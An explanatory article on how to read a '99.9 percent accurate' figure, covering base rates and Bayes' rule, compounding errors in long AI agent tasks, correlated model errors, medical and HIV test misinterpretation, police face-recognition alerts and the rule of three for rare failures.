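# Statistical literacy and human judgement when a tool is correct 99.9 percent of the time

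## What an accuracy of 99.9 percent does and does not say

Statistical literacy is the ability to understand, question and use statements about data and chance. One common statement is that a tool, such as a blood test, a fraud filter or a program that reads X-rays, is "99.9 percent accurate". Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the tool's output is correct. The error rate is one minus the accuracy, which here is 0.1 percent, or 1 case in 1,000.

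Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake together. A test for a disease can clear someone who is ill, which is a miss, or flag someone who is healthy, which is a false alarm. Suppose doctors screen 1,000 people, one of whom has the disease. The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of people screened who have the disease, here 0.1 percent. The table compares a working test with a sham test that returns "no" for everybody.

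| 1,000 people, one of them ill | Working test | Test that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 1 | 0 |
| Ill and cleared (miss) | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy and flagged (false alarm) | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy and cleared | 998 | 999 |
| Accuracy: correct results among all 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Sensitivity: share of the ill whom the test flags | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity: share of the healthy whom the test clears | 99.9% | 100% |
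| Positive predictive value: share of the flagged who are ill | 50% | none (it flags nobody) |

Both tests are right about 999 people, but the sham test finds nobody. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, specificity counts 999 times as much as sensitivity towards a test's accuracy. If the test's sensitivity falls from 100 percent to zero, its accuracy drops by only 0.1 percentage points. A sham test that always gives a negative result has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, which is 99.99 percent for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

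The working test errs on one person in 1,000, yet only half of its alarms are right, because healthy people so outnumber the ill that there are as many false alarms as correct ones. Many people think such an alarm is far more likely to be right, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Some tools, such as translation programs, do not test for a condition. Their output is either right or wrong, so accuracy is the natural figure to quote, though it still leaves out a good deal.

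### Many decisions and long chains

A million decisions at an error rate of 0.1 percent produce about 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be within a few dozen of that number (the standard deviation is about 32), so a company that runs the tool at this scale can plan for them. But a single user who consults the tool ten times a day waits 100 days for an error on average, and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100 days.

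Errors also compound within a task. If a task has n steps, each of them correct with probability p and independent of the rest, the chance that every step is correct is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. At 99.9 percent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps 37 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success drops to some level s:

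H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A tool has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at 99 percent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Each additional nine multiplies the feasible length by about ten, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can matter a lot in long work. But an even chance is a low standard, and for a 99 percent chance of completing the whole chain, a tool with 99.9 percent accuracy per step can take only 10 steps.

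Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked on an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average if it erred once in 1,000, and the chance of a flawless game would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for every move separately and repeatedly, and accepted an answer only when it led all the others by a margin of k votes. In their worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the vote picks the wrong move with probability

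(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.999, a margin of two reduces the error rate to about one in a million per step. Because the puzzle has more than a million steps, the chance of completing it without an error is still only 35 percent. A margin of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9 percent. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

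The method depends on each repeated attempt having an independent chance of being right. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one on a given move, taking more votes makes a mistake more likely. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as malformed output, partly to reduce errors that repeat across attempts.

The steps in real chains are seldom independent, so the chance of an unbroken run can be higher or lower than multiplying the accuracy of each step would suggest. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, the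 chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the worse the models did later. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats pⁿ as only a baseline, and illustrates the point with a small model of an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. At each step the agent has a 3 percent chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance per step of becoming irreversible. If errors are never corrected, about a tenth of runs reach 100 steps without an irreversible error. If the agent has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten do. Both versions use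 the same 3 percent error rate, which is thirty times the 0.1 percent at issue here.

In practice, errors often go uncorrected. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of real multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

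### Where the errors fall

A tool that is right on all 990 routine cases in every 1,000, and on 9 of the 10 difficult ones, has an accuracy of 99.9 percent. A specialist who sees only the difficult cases will find it wrong about 10 percent of the time, while a colleague who handles routine ones may never see it fail.

Errors that cluster in difficult cases can be easier to manage than random ones, because a user who recognises those cases can handle them by hand. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate does not distinguish between the two patterns. They ran 15 language models five times on each of 191 tasks and found that agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models. These agents failed much more often than once in 1,000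 runs, and 955 runs per model would have been too few to measure a failure rate that low.

A test from November 2026 gives a good measure of how errors cluster. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions to 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper from Google. The questions are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. A stricter score counted a family only if the model answered all four variants correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. On that score the same five models averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

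The drop is alarming for anybody who needs the same simple job done properly every time, but it is much smaller than independent errors would produce. At 97 percent per answer, 16 independent answers would all be correct only 61 percent of the time. So the mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of the families, while the models get most of the others right every time. The mistakes also cluster by type. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of them to visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

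These results do not show how often the models err in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt at the seed questions. The best models had single-try error rates of 2 to 4 percent, which is 20 to 40 times the error rate of a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, such a tool would pass 98.4 percent of the families.

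Errors can also repeat across every copy of a system. A thousand clerks who each get one file in 1,000 wrong will mostly get different files wrong, but a thousand copies of one deterministic program will all get the same files wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a 2021 argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when institutions share a model, which they called algorithmic monoculture, its errors become perfectly correlated across them and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. A second opinion from another copy of the same tool likewise adds nothing, because both copies are wrong on the same one case in 1,000. Two tools with that error rate whose errors were independent would both be wrong on only one case in a million.

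Buying the second tool from another company helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time; random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. These models were far less than 99.9 percent accurate, and whether the trend continues up to that level is unknown.

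How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions one compares, as Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Using random choice as the baseline overstates the excess, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two unconnected students would also tend to choose the same ones.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of that gap is surely due to justified agreement about weak applications. The rest is due to the models misjudging some applicants in the same way, and applying to another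 firm does not help those applicants much.

Finally, errors differ in severity. Two tools that each make 1,000 errors in a million decisions are both 99.9 percent accurate. If every error by the first tool costs 10 dollars, its errors cost an average of one cent per decision. If 999 of the second tool's errors cost 10 dollars each and the last costs 5 million, the average is about 5 dollars per decision. Engineers therefore multiply the probability of a failure by its expected severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same calculation to AI agents, most of whose failures are benign while a few are catastrophic.

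Even that product can hide a rare disaster in an average. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. One failure per 1,000 hours would be tolerable in a spelling checker, but it is a million times more frequent than that target allows.

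A careful reader of the figure would thus want to know which cases the tool gets wrong, who else relies on it and how serious a mistake would be. Research on whether people ask these questions covers both what they understand by a number like 99.9 percent and what they do when they work every day with a tool that is nearly always right.

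## Why people misjudge an alarm from an accurate test

If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a laboratory tests a million people, 100 of them have the disease. A test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9 percent each flags practically all of these. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the 999,900 healthy people, or about 1,000 people. So only 100 of the about 1,100 people who test positive have the disease, which is a positive predictive value of 9 percent.

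The same calculation works with percentages. The chance that a person is both ill and flagged is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The chance that a person is healthy and flagged anyway is the share of healthy people times the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value is the chance of a correct alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

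Mathematicians call this Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. For the test above it gives

(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.091

The rule is easier to use with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 999 for this test. That is very strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so multiplying them by 999 only raises them to about 1 to 10. The table shows the same test in groups with different prevalence.

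| Prevalence | Ill and flagged, per million | Healthy and flagged, per million | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,900 | 900 | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, most alarms are false when a condition is rarer than the test's false alarms. Negative results are much more reliable. If 1 in 10,000 people has the condition, only about one in ten million of those who test negative is ill.

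### What doctors and counsellors answer

In 1978 Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 physicians, junior hospital doctors and medical students how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Testing 1,000 people would produce one correct alarm and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 percent. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 percent. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014, *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*) put the same question to 61 people at a single hospital. Fourteen were right, and the most common answer was again 95 percent. Seniority didn't help much, as 6 of 25 attending physicians and 2 of 10 students answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

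The question is flawed because it omits the test's sensitivity, but that doesn't justify the popular answer of 95 percent. Lower sensitivity would mean fewer correct alarms, which would push the true figure below 2 percent. People who answer "95 percent" mistake the share of healthy people whom the test clears for the share of flagged people who are ill.

David Eddy found something similar in 1982 with a better-specified problem. He gave American physicians a breast-cancer prevalence of 1 percent, a mammography sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 9.6 percent. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, about 95 in 100 of them put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75 percent. The correct figure is just under 8 percent. Eddy's survey was informal, so "95 in 100" is best read as "nearly all".

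These are quiz questions, and a doctor might do better with a patient in the room. *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert, 1998) describes a test of this in which one of the three researchers posed as a client at 20 public health centres in Germany. He asked each counsellor what a positive HIV test would mean for a heterosexual man like him with no known risk. He took the test at 17 of the centres, waiting at least two weeks between tests so that the needle marks on his arms could heal and nobody would take him for a drug user.

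The study by Gigerenzer and colleagues is one of the few on how people judge a test that is about 99.9 percent accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues put the sensitivity at 99.8 percent and the specificity of the full procedure, in which a laboratory confirms positive results with further tests, at 99.99 percent. About 1 in 10,000 men like the client are infected, so a positive result would be right half the time. Yet 13 of 19 counsellors told the client that false positives do not occur. Ten of 18 said a positive result would make infection 100 percent certain, and five more put the chance at 99.9 percent or higher.

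Eight counsellors gave the same number for the sensitivity and the predictive value. Another five reasoned that repeated testing removes all false positives. This would be nearly true if each test erred independently, but the two types of HIV test are not independent, and some causes of error, such as antibodies that resemble those against HIV, are in the blood itself. One physician put the prevalence at 0.1 percent or slightly more and the sensitivity, the specificity and the predictive value at 99.9 percent each. These numbers cannot all be true, because testing 1,000 men would then produce about one correct alarm and one false one, which makes the predictive value about 50 percent.

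This mistake can harm people. Gigerenzer and colleagues retell the story of a young man from Dallas who became depressed and considered suicide after a positive test. He lived with the result for about 18 months before a doctor repeated the test and it came back negative.

After the study, the researchers sent their results and some guidelines to every counselling centre in Germany. Sixteen years later, Prinz, Feufel and colleagues (2015) repeated the visits at 32 centres, two chosen at random from each German state, for *What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*. Of the 30 counsellors who answered, 18 still claimed that a positive result was certain to be correct, and one gave a correct predictive value. But the test had improved. Its specificity was now 99.9996 percent, and 25 of every 26 positive results in low-risk men, or 96 percent, were correct. The claim of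 certainty was therefore off by 4 percentage points rather than 50, as before, although the counsellors understood the test no better.

### Judging by resemblance

In the classic demonstration of base-rate neglect, *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told 85 participants that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One of the men, Jack, was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

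By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given man is an engineer should be 5.4 times higher in the second group. If the first group says 50 percent, the second should say about 84 percent. The average answers were 50 and 55 percent. With no description, participants answered 30 and 70 percent, so they knew what the pool implied. But a description written to give no clue to the man's profession, saying he was well liked and had high ability and motivation, brought the median to 50 percent in both groups.

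Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge probability by resemblance. For example, if a description of Jack sounds like an engineer, people think he probably is one. In the same way, a positive result is typical of somebody who has the disease, so people assume that anyone who tests positive probably has it. They do not think of the many healthy people who also test positive.

Another of their experiments shows how people use a stated accuracy. Participants read sketches of schoolboys and ranked nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them years later. Some were told that such predictions are right about 55 percent of the time, others about 27 percent. When the evidence is less accurate, people should rely more on the base rates, which here are the numbers of students in each field. Participants who heard the lower figure were less confident (56 percent against 70), but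 their rankings were no closer to the base rates. They used the stated accuracy to judge how sure to be, but not to decide how much weight to give the sketches relative to the base rates.

### Counts instead of percentages

Perhaps the fault lies in the way the problem is put. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that nobody can conclude that the mind lacks a method for such problems without specifying the format of the information the method works on. Their alternative to percentages was natural frequencies, counts of cases as a person would meet them one after another. With these, Bayes' rule shrinks to

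PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The formula doesn't need a separate term for the base rate because the counts already contain it. Some whole-number statements leave the base rate out, though. For example, "999 of 1,000 ill people and 1 of 1,000 healthy people test positive" describes two groups of equal size, so a reader still has to account for how common the illness is.

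*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how physicians interpreted a screening test for colon cancer. The prevalence was 0.3 percent, the sensitivity 50 percent and the false-positive rate 3 percent. When 24 experienced physicians saw these percentages, their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive test ranged from 1 to 99 percent. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of them test positive. About 300 of the other 9,970 also test positive, so about 1 positive result in 20 is correct. Another 24 physicians received the numbers as counts like these, called natural frequencies, and 16 of them found the right answer.

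The problem was one of four in a study of 48 physicians in Munich. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that, across all four problems, the physicians answered correctly 10 percent of the time when the information was given as probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that this rose to 46 percent when it was given as natural frequencies.

Most people still get the problem wrong with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of research on the format in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4 percent of participants solved the problem with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. That is a large improvement, but 76 percent still got the answer wrong, including medical professionals, as the 2025 trial *Risk expression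 using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* points out. One reason is that many people convert the counts back into percentages before calculating.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that the mind should handle counts easily because people learned about risks for most of human history by meeting cases one at a time, while percentages are only a few centuries old. Other psychologists think counts help because they show how one group fits inside another. Readers can see, for example, that the 100 ill people with an alarm are part of the 1,100 people with an alarm. On this view, a good diagram would help just as much, and the reader still has to think the problem through.

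The two accounts differ on who should benefit from natural frequencies. The format should help nearly everybody if people process counts automatically, but if they have to reason about the sets, it should help those who are good at such reasoning. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested this in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* and found that individual differences in cognitive processing predicted how well people did. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave 342 college students problems in both formats, and natural frequencies mainly helped students who were already good with numbers. Both results favour the nested-sets account, and a success rate of 24 percent is hard to reconcile with a skill that comes naturally. According to the review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, there is now broad agreement that making the sets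 visible helps, whatever one thinks of the evolutionary explanation.

Counts can also mislead, because people tend to focus on the number of events and pay too little attention to the total, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In experiments that Denes-Raj and Epstein published in 1994, participants could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl had one red bean among ten, and the large one had up to nine among 100. Many people chose the large bowl because it had more red beans, though their chance of winning was lower. For the same reason, "1,000 errors in a million decisions" can sound worse than "0.1 percent", so a vendor and a critic may each quote a true figure and leave their readers with opposite impressions.

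### When ignoring the base rate is reasonable

Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that the literature had overstated base-rate neglect. He said that people seldom ignore base rates altogether, and that how much they use them depends on the task. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often unreliable or describe the wrong group, and in those cases it is sensible to give them less weight.

The experiments support much of this. Even in the engineer problem, the base rate had a small but statistically significant effect. The result also depends on whether participants believe the descriptions are a random sample. In *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988), participants came much closer to Bayes' rule when they drew the descriptions at random themselves than when they had to take the experimenter's word that the sample was random.

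His point about the wrong group matters in medicine. Doctors order many tests because a patient has symptoms, so these patients are not a random sample of the population. If the symptoms raise the chance of illness from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a positive result from the test at the start of this section is right 91 percent of the time. Positive results are also more reliable in groups at higher risk. Gigerenzer and colleagues assumed that 1.5 percent of gay men in Germany had HIV at the time, which would make 150 of every 151 positive tests in that group correct. A counsellor whose clients were mostly gay men might never have seen a false positive.

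Can this rescue the doctors and the counsellors? Hardly.

An answer of 95 percent to the Casscells question would be right only if nearly half of the people tested were ill. Manrai's team also told their respondents that the question was about screening, where the doctor knows nothing about anyone's symptoms, and the answers were no better. The counsellors knew the client's risk group because he had told them. The researchers had only a rough estimate of the prevalence in that group, based on blood donors and reported infections. But if the prevalence was 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the predictive value would rise from 50 to 67 percent, still far from certainty.

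### Numeracy and training

Some people are much better at these problems than others, and a short test can help identify them. Cokely and colleagues published the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test in 2012 because older tests were too easy to distinguish between educated people. One question is an application of Bayes' rule, though it doesn't mention the rule. In a forest, 20 percent of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20 percent chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5 percent chance. Test-takers must work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the answer is 50 percent.

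According to a 2026 study, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, people misinterpret test results mainly because of how they picture the problem, before they calculate anything. That suggests teaching them to translate probabilities into counts, known as natural frequencies, for themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram means before they learned to do this, and 87 percent could immediately afterwards.

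Less is known about whether such gains last. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that users of a computer tutorial by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which takes less than two hours, did not show the usual decay in what they had learned. In a 2001 comparison, people taught to construct counts also retained the skill better than people taught to put percentages into the formula. But these follow-ups covered weeks or months, and the participants solved exercises, not problems at work. Results over a longer period were discouraging at the German counselling centres, though the centres had received written guidelines rather than a course.

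### Face-recognition watchlists

Police forces now face the same arithmetic when they use live face recognition in the street. The system compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people wanted by the police or the courts, and alerts an officer to possible matches. Hardly anyone in a crowd is on the list. In February 2026, City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reported that counsel for London's Metropolitan Police had told the High Court that finding wanted people was like looking for needles in a dense haystack.

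In an early deployment in 2020, the same force's cameras scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and produced eight alerts, of which one was correct, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. Seven false alarms among 8,600 people is a rate of 0.08 percent, so the system was right about more than 99.9 percent of the people who were not on the list (its specificity), even though most of its alerts were wrong.

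Later systems are far better. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, the period its latest annual report covers. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the false-alert rate as 0.0003 percent, or ten people. Deployments led to 962 arrests that year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false. The force's more recent statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, again among more than three million faces.

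Two trials in 2026 used the same facial recognition algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40, with very different results. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in Western Australia scanned 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

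| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face scanned | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 88% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 4% |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial had the lowest rate of false alerts per face scanned in the table. Its single alert is too few to estimate a predictive value, but the trial still shows why the rate per face, which police forces like to publish, is of little use to an officer responding to an alert. The officer needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends on how many wanted people walk past. With a specificity of only 99.9 percent, the Australian trial would have produced about 900 false alerts alongside its 201 correct ones, so 18 percent of alerts would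 have been correct.

These figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody counts those who pass unrecognised. Perhaps no one on the list walked through the railway stations, or some did and the system failed to match them. British Transport Police had chosen settings to minimise false alerts, and stricter settings generally cause more misses.

The false alerts may also fall unevenly across racial groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether eight is surprising, even in so small a sample, depends on who was in the crowd and on the watchlist. If half of the people scanned were Black and the errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time. If a fifth were Black, that would happen less than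 once in 10,000 times.

An officer compares the two faces before deciding whether to stop somebody, which should catch some of the false alerts. But police still stopped Shaun Thompson at London Bridge in 2024 after a false match and held him for around 30 minutes. Searches that start from a picture of an unknown suspect are riskier, because the culprit may not be in the database, in which case every match is wrong. According to *Police use of inaccurate facial recognition risks misidentification and wrongful arrests*, a statement by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, Britain's police inspectorate found that some officers treat such matches as evidence. In the United States, a search wrongly linked Kimberlee Williams to a bank fraud in Maryland, which her lawyers say she had never visited. Police arrested her in Oklahoma in 2021, and she spent six months in jail before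 prosecutors dropped the case.

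## Learning about rare failures from experience

Everyday experience with a tool is a poor guide to its rare failures. After 50 uses, the chance of having seen no failure is 95 percent if the tool is 99.9 percent accurate and 61 percent if it is 99 percent accurate. Most users of either tool will therefore have seen no failures, though one tool fails ten times as often as the other. By Bayes' rule, 50 uses without a failure raise the odds that a user has the more accurate tool by a factor of only 1.6. A user who started with even odds should now be 61 percent sure of having the more accurate one.

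| Uses | No failure at 99% accuracy | No failure at 99.9% | No failure at 99.99% | Highest error rate a clean record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | practically 0% | 5% | 74% | 0.1% |

### The rule of three

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If a tool has an error rate e and its errors are independent, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject an error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

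(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call the result an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. This means that a tool with a failure rate above the limit would rarely have produced the record. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the tool's failure rate is below the limit. Confusing the two is the same kind of mistake the counsellors made when they took a test's sensitivity for its predictive value.

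Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can only rule out a death rate above about 3 percent.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool's error rate is at most 0.1 percent, a tester needs 2,995 independent cases without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up). At ten uses a day, that takes about 300 days, and the user has to check every result. A user who notices only half of the errors needs twice as many cases.

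A tool that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test, since its chance of getting 2,995 cases in a row right is 5 percent. If an error turns up, the tester needs more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control programs that learn by trial and error, gives figures for a much looser standard, a failure rate of at most 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. That takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For an error rate of at most 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the same method requires about 4,700 cases with one error and 6,300 with two.

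The rule of three uses only the number of clean cases, which can waste other information about the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being candid rather than conservative, and for including whatever else one knows about the risk. Combining several cautious estimates also makes the total more cautious, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a job passes through three tools, each with 300 clean cases behind it. The rule puts the upper limit on each tool's error rate at 1 percent, which adds up to 3 percent for the job. But 300 clean runs of the whole job would be about the same evidence and would put the limit at 1 percent.

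The 5 percent convention also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the regulator should release it only if a safe model would be at least 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce the clean record. By the paper's calculation, this requires at least 915 clean trials if an unsafe model fails once in 100 trials, and 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions about testing, and are about twice what (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.01 would give, where e is the unsafe model's failure rate and n is the number of trials.

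Even a long record may contain no example of some kinds of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If three kinds have each occurred once in 3,000 cases, that chance is about 0.1 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares upper limits on this chance by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 in which the researchers know every failure.

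### Stated risks and experienced risks

People react differently to a small risk they have read about and one they know from experience. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes choices between gambles with stated odds. People choose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and small probabilities get too much weight. In the 1992 version of the theory the weight is

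w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

For losses, the typical participant's choices fitted a γ of 0.69. At that value, a stated 0.1 percent chance of a loss has a weight of 0.84 percent, as if the risk were about eight times as large. This weight is an extrapolation, because the experiments behind the formula used larger probabilities, but it fits many people's readiness to insure against remote dangers.

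Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found the opposite pattern when people had to learn the odds themselves. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. In one problem, they could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who had sampled.

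Checking a tool's output is a similar choice, because the user gives up a little time on every check to avoid a rare, large loss. The rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5 percent, which corresponds to a tool that is correct 97.5 percent of the time.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain some disagreements between parents and doctors about vaccination. Parents could read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and that about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same numbers, but they also remember many vaccinated children who had neither reaction.

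Small samples explain much of the gap. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This shortfall is due to chance. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent event, about 392 will see it less than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice.

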